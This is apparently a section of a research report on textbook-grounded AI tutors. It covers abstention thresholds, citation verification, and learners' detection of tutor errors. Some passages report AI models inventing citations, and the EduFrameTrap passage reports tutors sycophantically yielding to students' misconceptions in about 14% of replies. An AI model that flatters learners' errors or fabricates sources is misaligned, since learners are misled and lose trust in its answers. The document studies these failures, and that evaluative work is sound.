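Staying close to the text can make an answer less useful even when the book contains relevant material. *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, a paper by Henkel, Levonian and colleagues for the 2024 Educational Data Mining conference, compared GPT-3.5's answers under three prompts to each of 51 questions that school students had posted on a mathematics forum. The first prompt included no textbook passage. The second included a section of an algebra textbook and asked the model to use it only if it was relevant. The third instructed the model to "Reference content from this textbook section in your response".

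Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked the answers and preferred those from the second prompt. They judged the answers from the third prompt to be closest to the textbook, but didn't rank them measurably above answers written without the book. The researchers rated only 33.3% of the retrieved sections as at least partly relevant to the question, although 70.6% were on the right topic. But relevance had no significant relation to the rankings, so there is little evidence that poor search results explain why the third prompt's answers didn't rank higher. The study measured the preferences of nine adults, not what students learned, and Henkel and colleagues warn that the best answer for learning may not be the one a student prefers.

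People also dislike refusals, even compared with wrong answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 responses each from an AI system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. Hallucinated answers fell in between, even though participants rated them as less accurate than correct ones. Giving a reason for the refusal, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Refusals also didn't lead people to judge the system's other answers as more accurate.

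Satisfaction is the wrong target for a tutor, because a learner who is happy with a false account of ARC-AGI-3 is worse off than one who is annoyed by a refusal and looks it up. The participants were also rating general-knowledge answers, not preparing for an exam. The finding still matters because a learner who keeps getting refusals can switch to a general chatbot, whose answers the course does not control.

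### Refusing, labelling and pointing elsewhere

A plain refusal suits questions where a wrong answer would do harm and the tutor has nothing better to offer, such as whether a topic will be in the exam. It is a poor response to a learner on an AI course who asks what a logarithm is. Even if the book doesn't explain logarithms, any current model can, and the explanation won't go out of date.

Where the book has no full answer, the tutor can answer from the model's memory and label the answer as general knowledge from outside the course. The label has to identify the source of the statement, and hedging does not do that. In Mohammadi's scoring, "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" still counts as a claim about X. The label also warns the learner that the answer's terms or notation may differ from the book's.

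For recent developments, it is usually safer for the tutor to point the student to another source. The models that Lai and Huang tested contained very little information about events after their training ended, and labeling such an answer doesn't improve it. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. When its documents don't cover a question, the assistant says so and directs the user to other resources or to staff. A separate filter removes sales pitches and other irrelevant messages before the search. *BLADE*'s instructions also require the tutor to say when it lacks evidence, and they forbid made-up citations. Neither project measured how often its assistant correctly reports that its sources don't cover a question.

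The course author should supply the sources the tutor refers learners to. If the tutor picks them from memory, it may invent a source or send the learner to a page that no longer exists. A short list with one reliable address for each fast-moving topic is far easier to maintain than the answers themselves.

### When an answer is worth the risk

The choice between answering and abstaining depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one does. Let a correct answer gain 1 point, a wrong answer lose c points and an abstention score 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

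p · 1 − (1 − p) · c = p(1 + c) − c.

This is greater than 0 exactly when

p > c / (1 + c).

If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses three, then c = 3 and the threshold is 3/4. With an 80% chance of being right, answering scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 · 3 = 0.2 points. With a 60% chance, it scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 · 3 = −0.6 points, so the tutor should abstain.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts from the threshold instead. It proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes, which is the same rule solved for c. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) It also suggests that models guess so readily because most popular tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". That makes c and the threshold both 0, so even a wild guess is worth making.

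Writing the threshold into a tutor's prompt may not be enough to make the tutor follow it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train models to follow such targets did not make them behave differently at different targets, and proposes a new training method. A builder who writes "75%" into a prompt should check that the tutor abstains more often at 75% than at 50%. The rule also needs a reliable estimate of p, which a model's stated confidence may not provide.

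The penalty c for a wrong answer should vary with the question. It is small for a function name, because a wrong name usually crashes the program within a minute, and larger for a benchmark score, because the learner may repeat a wrong score in an essay.

Abstaining isn't always worth exactly 0, either. If the tutor's reply without an answer is worth b points, answering pays only when p(1 + c) − c > b, or

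p > (c + b) / (1 + c).

With c = 3, a pointer to a good source worth 0.2 points raises the threshold from 75% to 80%. A bare refusal that wastes the learner's time, and so scores −0.2 points, lowers it to 70%. A tutor therefore needs to guess less if it is better at pointing learners to other sources.

When the book answers only part of a question, the tutor applies the rule to each part. As an invented example, let c = 3 and b = 0, and suppose the tutor has a 95% chance of describing ARC-AGI-2 correctly from the book and a 40% chance of describing ARC-AGI-3 correctly from memory.

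| Reply | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Answer both parts | 0.80 − 1.40 = −0.60 |
| Refuse the whole question | 0 |
| Answer the covered part and admit the gap | 0.80 |

When the book doesn't fully answer a question, a partial answer is best, and no answer is better than a full one. But a tutor can't use how fully the book covers a question to estimate p, the probability that the book's answer is right. For example, the book fully covers the question about the best score on ARC-AGI-2, but the chance that its 3% is right in December 2026 is practically zero. A tutor should lower p accordingly whenever the validity record lists a replacement.

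### A reply to the ARC-AGI-3 question

When a learner asks how ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 differ, a tutor that has only the book of May 2025 could reply:

> The course book's chapter on benchmarks describes ARC-AGI-2 as a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. I found nothing about ARC-AGI-3 in the book, which was finished in May 2025, so I can't use it to compare the two tests. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-2, is a good place to find out what the test-taker has to do in ARC-AGI-3 and what the score measures. If the two scores measure different things, you can't compare the percentages directly.

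The tutor says "I found nothing" instead of "the book doesn't mention it" because its search may have missed a passage, as it did for most comparisons in the database course. To reduce that risk, the tutor should search for each test separately before it replies, including an exact search for each name. It also doesn't guess from the name that ARC-AGI-3 is a harder set of grid puzzles. The tutor doesn't need to know anything about the new test to give its last piece of advice, which is not to treat the two scores as marks on one scale.

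If the model's training data includes the launch and its chance of being right clears the threshold, the tutor can replace the admission that it can't compare the tests with a labelled addition:

> ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive games without instructions, and a system's score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. This comes from general knowledge, not from the course book.

If the author has added a dated correction about ARC-AGI-3, the tutor can cite that instead, and the question is no longer partly covered.

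## Checking that citations support the answer

A citation lets a learner check an answer against the book, but only if the cited page supports the answer. A page can fail to support the answer in four ways.

| Failure | Example | Effect of retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | The tutor cites page 412 of a book with 380 pages | Prevents most cases |
| The source exists but doesn't say this | A claim about a vaccine cites a study in ophthalmology | Prevents some cases |
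| The source says this under a condition that the answer drops | "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3", without the special setup that this score needed | Little |
| The source says this but is outdated | "The best AI systems score 3% on ARC-AGI-2" | None, and can cause it |

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives a real example of a citation that doesn't support its claim, found in the output of an AI agent that searches biomedical databases. The output gave a vaccine's effectiveness as about 91%, which was roughly right, and named the right trial. But the identifier beside the claim belonged to a paper that never mentions a vaccine.

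### Invented sources

Models invent sources most often when they cite from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. They searched four indexes of published work for each title the models gave. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that none of the indexes contained. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses, and 21.3% of the references it did give were invented.

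When the title and identifier matched a real paper, the model listed the authors correctly only 51.7% of the time. When it got the list wrong, it had usually named the first author correctly and made up the others. The test was hard, though, because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference was itself made up, though it had appeared in print, so the model had no original paper to recall.

The best current models do far better with statutes. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) asked 33 models questions from Thai court decisions and checked every section of law they cited against the statute book. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692, while the small open model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53.0%. With a search tool, the rate of invented sections was zero or close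 to it for all 13 commercial models. Several small models rarely or never called the tool, and some of these still invented around a fifth of their citations. A tutor that always searches before the model writes does not depend on the model to call the tool.

Systems that search the open web still invent some links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By that measure, eight models with web search invented 4.8% of their links. Two deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7%. The higher rate came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3%, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed. In the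 paper's main comparison, letting three models test their links with a small program and replace the bad ones cut the share of broken links from 5–16% to under 1%.

Automated audits can also produce false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its earlier version, which reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers did not lead to a source. According to the paper, a space lost in reading a PDF can make a real identifier look invented.

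A textbook-grounded tutor can prevent almost all invented page citations. The program can check each citation against the list of pages it retrieved and reject any that aren't on the list before the learner sees them.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

Checking whether a page supports a claim is harder, and search helps less. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models research questions, required a citation for each factual claim, and had another model read the cited sources. One answer correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but claimed the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

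In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models with web search write cited reports. They then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the stated facts. For the 11 commercial models, 81–96% of the cited pages were on topic, but far fewer supported the facts. The table compares these results with those of the other audits.

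| System | Retrieval | Source invented or link broken | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models released in 2026 (Topaz and colleagues) | None | 35.3% | Not measured |
| GPT-5.2 (Fan and colleagues) | None | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Fan and colleagues) | None | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (Fan and colleagues) | Web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Fan and colleagues) | Web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
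| 11 commercial models (Onweller and colleagues) | Web search | 0–6% | 23–61% |
| Three open models (Jeong) | Biomedical databases | 0.7% | 15.9%, and 46.7% only partly supported |

In the rows from Fan and colleagues, a claim with an invented source can count in both columns. The studies used different questions and standards, so comparing the same model with and without search is more reliable than comparing models across studies. Search cut GPT-5.2's invented sources by more than three-quarters, but its unsupported claims by less than a third.

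Language models did most of the judging, and their results differed. Jeong's figure was 15.9% with one model and 10.6% with a second, and both models read only titles and abstracts. Onweller and colleagues treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, so they may have counted claims that the citation was not meant to support.

Journalists from 22 public broadcasters also found serious problems when they assessed four assistants' answers about the news for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). According to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with under 25% for each of the others. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope several months after his death.

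None of these audits counted dropped conditions separately, though Jeong's partly supported claims probably include some. The closest evidence for answers from a supplied text is Mohammadi's pilot, where models exaggerated some of the text's claims even after careful instructions.

When a model searches more, its sources can support fewer of its claims. Onweller and colleagues found that sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims when it could make 2 tool calls, but only 17% when it could make up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, support fell from 80% to 58%. Showing a model more of each source seems to help. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that this raised the share of a small model's cited claims supported by their sources from 45% to 58%. A textbook-grounded tutor needs only a few passages per question, so its builder can include the whole page around each one.

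### Finding the right page

If the search misses the page that answers the question, the tutor can't cite it. In *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering*, Chen, Li and colleagues measured how often this happens with a 628-page university mathematics textbook. They had a model write one question per page and kept 477 after reviewing them by hand. They counted a search as successful only if it returned the page that the question came from.

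| Search method | Right page first | In the top three | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best embedding model (voyage-3-large) | 68.6% | 91.0% | 95.8% | 99.4% |
| Keyword search | 57.9% | 78.0% | 85.5% | 92.9% |
| Weakest embedding model (multilingual-e5) | 45.7% | 70.2% | 79.5% | 87.0% |

When the best search gives the model ten pages, the right one is among them for about 474 of the 477 questions. But a tutor that cites only the top result would cite the wrong page for 150 questions. Of those wrong pages, 46.0% were within two pages of the right one, often because a theorem and its proof were on neighbouring pages. Another 35.3% were in a different chapter and could mislead a student.

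A tutor can retrieve the wrong page and still answer correctly. Using ten pages instead of one raised the success rate of the best search method by about 31 points, but the word overlap between the tutor's answers and the reference answers rose only from 0.523 to 0.547 on a scale of 0 to 1. Word overlap is a weak measure for mathematics, though, because two correct proofs may share few words.

The best search method ranked the correct page first 68.6% of the time. When GPT-4o mini reordered the top five pages, that rate fell to 59.3%, and the model sometimes listed page numbers that the search hadn't returned. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest showing students the top three pages instead. That is reasonable for finding something to read, but a citation should name the page that supports the claim, and that page may not be among the three.

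These rates are probably higher than a tutor would achieve with real students. The questions shared 72% of their words with the source page, but a confused student may not know the book's terms.

*Textbook-Embedded Virtual Teaching Assistant That Answers CS1 Questions With Verifiable Citations* (Han and Emara, 2026) describes an assistant for a first programming course at the University of Toronto that links to sections instead of pages. The program stores each passage with its chapter and section. For questions about past exams, a keyword search finds the likely section, and an embedding search then ranks its passages. Other questions go straight to the embedding search. The model receives ten passages and returns an answer with the names of the sections it used. The program then turns those names into links.

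A teaching assistant judged 93% of the answers accurate and 83% complete, and 89% of the references correct. Han and Emara don't report how many answers the teaching assistant checked, and there was no second judge. Citing the right section is also easier than citing the right page, so the 89% can't be compared with the 68.6% for the mathematics book. Still, if about one reference in ten is wrong, a student who follows several links in an evening is likely to come across a wrong one.

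### Checking an answer claim by claim

A builder can add a program that tests each answer against the course material before the learner sees it. *EduGuard*, a tutor for introductory programming by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, works this way:

1. A program classifies the question, for example as a request for an explanation or for a finished assignment, and retrieves five passages of course material.
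2. The tutor chooses a kind of help, such as a hint, and Llama 3.1 8B writes a draft.
3. The program splits the draft into claims, each small enough to check by itself.
4. For each claim, it searches the course material again and retrieves three passages.
5. A separate, smaller model estimates the probability that each passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim follows from the passage.
6. If too many claims lack support, or the draft gives away a solution that the course forbids, Llama rewrites it once. If the second draft also fails, the tutor declines to answer and offers guidance.

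The score for claim cⱼ is the highest entailment probability among its three passages, and the claim counts as supported if that score is at least 0.65:

sⱼ = max P(passage e entails cⱼ), over the three passages

U = (number of claims with sⱼ < 0.65) / (number of claims).

EduGuard requests a rewrite if U is above 0.20. Suppose it checked this answer about ARC-AGI-2 against the imaginary May 2025 textbook. The scores are invented.

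| Claim | Score | Supported by the book? | True in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The puzzles are made of coloured grids | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| Each puzzle shows a few inputs with their outputs | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |
| The test-taker applies the rule to a new grid | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
| The best AI systems score 3% | 0.98 | Yes | No |
| Anyone can solve every puzzle | 0.20 | No | No |

One of the five claims is unsupported, so U = 1/5 = 0.20. A rewrite is required only when U exceeds 0.20, so the learner gets the answer unchanged, with two false claims in it. A second unsupported claim would raise U to 0.40 and trigger a rewrite.

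The rule is also stricter for short answers. An answer with four claims fails if one is unsupported (1/4 = 0.25), while an answer with ten claims passes with two unsupported (2/10 = 0.2). A builder who wants every claim to have support could instead delete or label each unsupported claim.

### What EduGuard gains from the check

Hossain and colleagues tested the tutor on 600 questions that instructors and teaching assistants had written. They also removed or replaced the checker to measure its contribution.

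| Version | Correct answers | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Full EduGuard | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama checks its own answers | 87.4% | 7.7% |
| No checker | 86.8% | 10.0% |
| Retrieval only, without EduGuard's other controls | 84.8% | 10.8% |

The separate checker halved the hallucination rate, and the confidence intervals with and without it don't overlap. Its advantage over having Llama check itself is less certain, because those intervals overlap. On 150 questions from public forums about Harvard's CS50 programming course, EduGuard's hallucination rate was 6.8%, compared with 9.2% for a simpler tutor that checked its own answers, but these intervals also overlap.

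The hallucination figures should be treated with some caution. Hossain and colleagues define hallucination and grounding as the shares of unsupported and supported claims, which should add up to 100%. EduGuard's add up to 94.3% (4.9% and 89.4%), and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The definition also counts a claim as supported if the retrieved evidence supports it, and the checker selects for that same support, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The rise in correct answers is smaller, but it is better evidence that the tutor improved.

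The researchers also varied the share of unsupported claims that EduGuard allows:

| Unsupported claims allowed | Hallucination | Needless refusals or rewrites | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 87.9% |
| 15% | 4.3% | 13.8% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 90.1% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 7.1% | 89.6% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 88.8% |

A stricter limit removes more hallucinations but also blocks more good answers. The 20% setting has the highest share of correct answers, but the differences are small and the intervals overlap. The researchers didn't vary the 0.65 cut-off for a single claim, which matters just as much. A builder would need to set both the limit and the cut-off using questions from the course.

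Hossain and colleagues examined 110 errors and found that the most common cause, at 31%, was that the search hadn't found enough evidence. Another 24% involved claims about how code behaves. A checker that only compares texts can't verify these claims, so the tutor has to run the program.

In the pilot, ten students each did one task with EduGuard and a matched one with a tutor based on GPT-4o mini. Their average test score rose from 68.4% to 81.2% with EduGuard and from 67.9% to 74.2% with the other tutor. With so few students, the intervals for the final scores overlap. The students took the test immediately after each task, so it didn't measure how much they remembered later. The two tutors also used different models and gave different kinds of help, so even a clear difference would not show that claim checking caused it.

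### Why an outdated claim passes

EduGuard checks the tutor's answer against the same course material the answer came from. If the book contains the sentence "The best AI systems score 3% on ARC-AGI-2", that sentence entails the tutor's claim almost perfectly, so the checker approves it. In the example above, the outdated claim gets the highest score of the five.

The checker would even penalise the right answer. If the model had learned the 95.8% score and used it, the book wouldn't support that claim. U would rise to 2/5 = 0.40, and EduGuard would trigger a rewrite "using verifier feedback", which could change the answer back to 3%.

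Adding a correction to the course material gives the correct claim support, but the old claim still has support too, because the checker takes the highest score among three passages and ignores any passage that contradicts the claim. If the search returns both the old page and the correction, the 3% claim still scores 0.98 because of the old page. The checker also has to look for contradictions unless the author has removed the old page from the index.

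An entailment test can also pass an answer that leaves out a condition. If a page reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a special setup, it literally entails that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Stronger models make a related mistake when they check citations. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), frontier models accepted 40–63% of legal citations whose source was on the right topic but made a different point.

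Checking the page or section number reveals even less, because a number can stay the same while the text changes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues give the example of a Thai bankruptcy rule that protected certain buyers under "the two preceding sections". An amendment changed that phrase to "Section 115", which removed the protection under section 114, but the rule kept its own number.

The researchers measured the effect by giving 13 open models the right sections of law in the wrong version. On 428 questions where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, this lowered the answers' average grade by 0.45 points out of 10 and their average score for citing the right sections by 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1. They conclude that the citation score barely reflects the error, but the two drops are about the same fraction of their scales, so the bankruptcy example is more convincing than the averages.

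The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that no current benchmark audits the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability. For a textbook, reliability includes what Ahmed and colleagues call temporal applicability, or whether the evidence still applies when the question is asked. A validity record provides this information, which an entailment score lacks.

A builder could therefore accept a claim only if a passage entails it and the record shows no replacement for that passage by the date of the question. Under this rule, the 3% claim fails despite its score of 0.98, U rises to 0.40, and the tutor has to rewrite the answer. Hossain and colleagues didn't test such a rule, but Shah and colleagues' test of status lines suggests that it could work if the record is correct. The prompt for the rewrite must also include the newer score, which the record can supply.

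## Whether learners notice errors, and what overreliance costs them

The search, the model and the citation checker can all miss an outdated claim because they use the same book, which leaves the learner to catch it. Learners rely too much on the tutor when they accept a wrong answer, or when they let it do work they need to do themselves in order to learn. The second kind of overreliance can do harm even if every answer is right.

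### Planted errors in a statistics course

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics learners were studying. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site resembling Coursera and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. They also had an online textbook and a search engine. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

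Errors were easier to catch in this study than they would be in most real courses. Learners still had only about a 15% chance of reporting one, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. Learners who met errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they could do the work. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap of at least 30 points is hard to explain by such differences.

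The textbook and the search engine helped so little because learners often saw no reason to open them. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed, but a beginner may have no beliefs about the topic, or wrong ones. Others trusted the chatbot's knowledge over their own, especially on a new topic, and its fluent, confident wording encouraged this. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. In a follow-up by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty.

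People with little experience of chatbots and non-native speakers of English were less likely to report the chatbot's errors. The errors hurt performance on the practice problems more among women and among learners who knew little statistics beforehand. Li suggests that instructors might withhold the chatbot from students who are first learning a concept and let them use it later, when they revise for a test. This would protect the most vulnerable learners, but it would also take the tutor away from the students with the most questions.

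A rough calculation gives the cost to a whole class. Take the middle of each range, 63% without errors and 27.5% with them. If the tutor misleads learners on a share e of the problems, the average score falls by about

e × (63 − 27.5) = 35.5e points.

The class loses just under 2 points if the tutor makes errors on one problem in twenty, and about 18 if it makes them on every second problem. A good tutor in a stable subject should have a lower error rate than either. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, reviewers found five factual errors in 3,617 messages that Google's tutoring model LearnLM had drafted for mathematics pupils. But school mathematics doesn't change from month to month. In a chapter on what AI models can currently do, the error rate e depends mostly on how many of the facts have changed since the author wrote it.

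A class may notice an error that most of its members miss. If each learner has a 15% chance of reporting an error, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n learners reports it is 1 − 0.85ⁿ, or about 80% for ten learners. This estimate is optimistic because learners who share a textbook will tend to miss the same errors, and most tutors don't pay learners to report them.

### Why other experiments got different results

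Learners coped much better in a preregistered mathematics trial from the same year. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 people to get no feedback or feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. Each person worked on twelve problems and answered the same questions before and after each lesson. People whose feedback was always right improved more than those who got none, and so did people whose feedback was always wrong.

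The group with entirely faulty feedback spent longer on the problems and felt more confused than the group without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners spotted the mistakes and thought harder as a result. They report no significant gain for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time. Perhaps people can learn to dismiss a source that is always wrong, but not one that is right half the time. The evidence is weak, because a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another don't establish that the groups differ. A tutor people use would also be wrong far less often, which might make its errors harder to spot.

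In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and correct explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. After misleading explanations, the students' confidence wasn't reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so they couldn't have used it to decide what to check.

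*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) similarly found, in an online experiment with people who knew little about the subject, that explaining the correct answer didn't reliably teach them more than simply showing it. Participants still rated the explanations as more effective. Novices may not know enough to follow the reasoning. If so, they can still pick up a wrong conclusion from a bad explanation, even though they would learn little from a good one.

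Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four physics solutions written by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong, and asked them outright whether each was correct. The students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions, but also 21% of the right ones.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the learners were trying to do. Deutsch and Oca's students had been told to judge solutions, half of which were wrong. Li's learners wanted to solve their practice problems, and checking the chatbot was extra work. The type of error also matters. A learner can redo a calculation and see that the feedback is wrong, but can't check a diagnosis or a statistical definition that way.

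The third difference is prior knowledge. The engineering students had taken or were taking a course in the subject, while the medical students were novices. In the mathematics trial, people who knew more were better at recognising faulty feedback, but this didn't change how much they learned from it.

Teaching learners to doubt everything would be the wrong response. Suppose a tutor gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, to learners as sceptical as those in Deutsch and Oca's study. They would reject about 46 of the wrong answers and 200 of the right ones, so fewer than one rejection in five would be justified. Experience with AI may not improve their judgement. Students who made more use of AI judged the solutions less accurately (a correlation of −0.36), though with 38 students and four solutions this is weak evidence.

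Asking the tutor again is also a poor way to check its answer. Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each question 100 times, and for both of the wrong solutions they used, it chose the same wrong answer in most attempts. A tutor that retrieves the same outdated page each time is likely to repeat its error just as consistently.

Learners who do notice a mistake may dismiss it. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes a computer science student whose AI tutor accepted an incorrect description of some code. The description said that the code removed everything except strings from a list, but it actually removed the strings. The student realised this only after seeing the tutor's model answers, and called the mistake "expected". Students thought less of a tutor after noticing a mistake, but they usually explained the mistake away or played it down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected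 it.

### Statements that used to be true

All of these erroneous statements were false from the start. So were those in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), in which children wrote instructions for their own chatbots. When a model rated the instructions as poor, a program rewrote the chatbot's reply to make it false but keep it fluent. The errors stopped once the instructions improved. This may be a good way to teach children that chatbots make things up, but a child could also conclude that careful instructions prevent errors, which isn't true of errors caused by outdated information.

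No study found so far has planted outdated statements and measured whether learners notice them. There is reason to expect learners to notice these less often than false statements, because most of the usual checks depend on the same book the tutor teaches from.

| Check | False statement | Outdated statement |
|---|---|---|
| Look it up in the textbook | Usually exposes it | Confirms it |
| Follow the tutor's citation | Often exposes it | Leads to a real page that agrees |
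| Compare it with what one already knows | Works if one knows the topic | Fails if one learned the topic from the same book |
| Ask the tutor again | May produce a different answer | Usually produces the same answer |
| Search the web | Usually exposes it | Exposes it if one finds a newer page |

Li's learners had a textbook and a search engine and still missed most errors. If a statement had been outdated, only the search engine would have helped. But some outdated statements are easy to check. ARC Prize's website lists the best score on ARC-AGI-2, and anyone who follows AI news would be suspicious of a figure of 3%.

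Course grades could hide the harm, because a learner who writes "3%" in an exam based on the same book is marked correct. An experiment on outdated statements therefore has to mark learners against the facts at the time of the test. Apart from that, Li's design would need little change. One group could use a tutor with the old passage, another could see the same passage with the dates from the validity record, and a third could have the current facts.

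### Tutors that give way to a mistaken learner

Sometimes a learner makes an error and the tutor doesn't correct it. A model is called sycophantic when it gives up a correct position to please the user. TUM's *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026) describes EduFrameTrap, a test for sycophancy by Enkelejda Kasneci and Gjergji Kasneci. It pairs 360 misconceptions from six subjects, including computer science, with correct explanations and a framing that makes each misconception sound credible.

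In every dialogue, the student states the misconception, the tutor responds, and the student presses for agreement. The student may switch to advanced terminology, appeal to a teacher or class notes, or ask the tutor not to make them feel wrong. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in to this pressure in about 14% of 4,529 replies. GPT-5.2 resisted the switch of terminology better than appeals to authority or emotion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was weaker when the terminology changed. Both are older models. Kasneci and Kasneci treat the 14% as a warning sign, not as an estimate of how often this happens in real courses.

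They didn't measure how learning is affected when a tutor gives in to a learner's misconception, but Li's interviews suggest that some learners wouldn't notice the error. These learners checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they believed, so they wouldn't check one that agreed with their misconception.

A tutor with an old book may also reject a learner's correct answer. Suppose a learner says the best score on ARC-AGI-2 is above 90%. The tutor, going by the book, corrects this to 3%, and the learner replies that ARC Prize's website gives a much higher figure. To the tutor, this looks just like the appeals to authority in EduFrameTrap. But the student in that test is always wrong, so a tutor that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, and it would also keep giving this learner the 3% figure.

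The tutor on Coursera praised the learner's objections without acting on them. When a learner objects, a tutor should check the validity record and then a source the author has approved, and change its answer only if the evidence supports the learner.

### Correct answers that replace practice

Relying on a tutor can hurt learning even when the tutor is right. Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024) reported on a University of Pennsylvania study in which high school students who used AI to help with maths practice problems did worse on the exam than students who had practised without it. Those using AI were likely to copy the answers and engage less with the material.

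Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, studied a course assistant that used RAG and had reached about 2,000 students in six computer science courses by spring 2024. Students relied on it heavily for homework. To limit this, the assistant checked each question against stored assignments and gave hints if it found a match. It responded with a question of its own in only about 11% of the sampled conversations, and students in advanced courses often ignored these questions. The researchers, some of whom worked for the company that made the assistant, recorded how students used it but had no comparison group to show what students learned.

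### The University of Maryland trial

In autumn 2025, a large trial at the University of Maryland randomly assigned 15 professors to add an AI assistant to their classes and 15 to teach without it, as Barshay (2026) recounts in *Same researcher, opposite results*. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used RAG to draw on course materials that the instructor had selected. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, compared grades and online activity for 2,379 students.

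The researchers report the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' results are spread. When they compared sections of the same course, they estimated that final grades fell by 0.37 SD. If grades follow a bell curve, that drop takes an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Activity on the course website also fell, and participation, which includes quizzes, discussions and submitted assignments, fell most.

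These effects are too large for the assistant's answers to have caused them. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out from the paper's own figures that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If it affected only those students, the effect on them would have to be about 6.7 times the average effect across everyone with access.

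| Outcome | Effect of access | Implied effect on each user |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD | −2.5 SD |
| Views of course pages | −0.37 SD | −2.5 SD |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 SD | −3.4 SD |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 SD | −6.0 SD |

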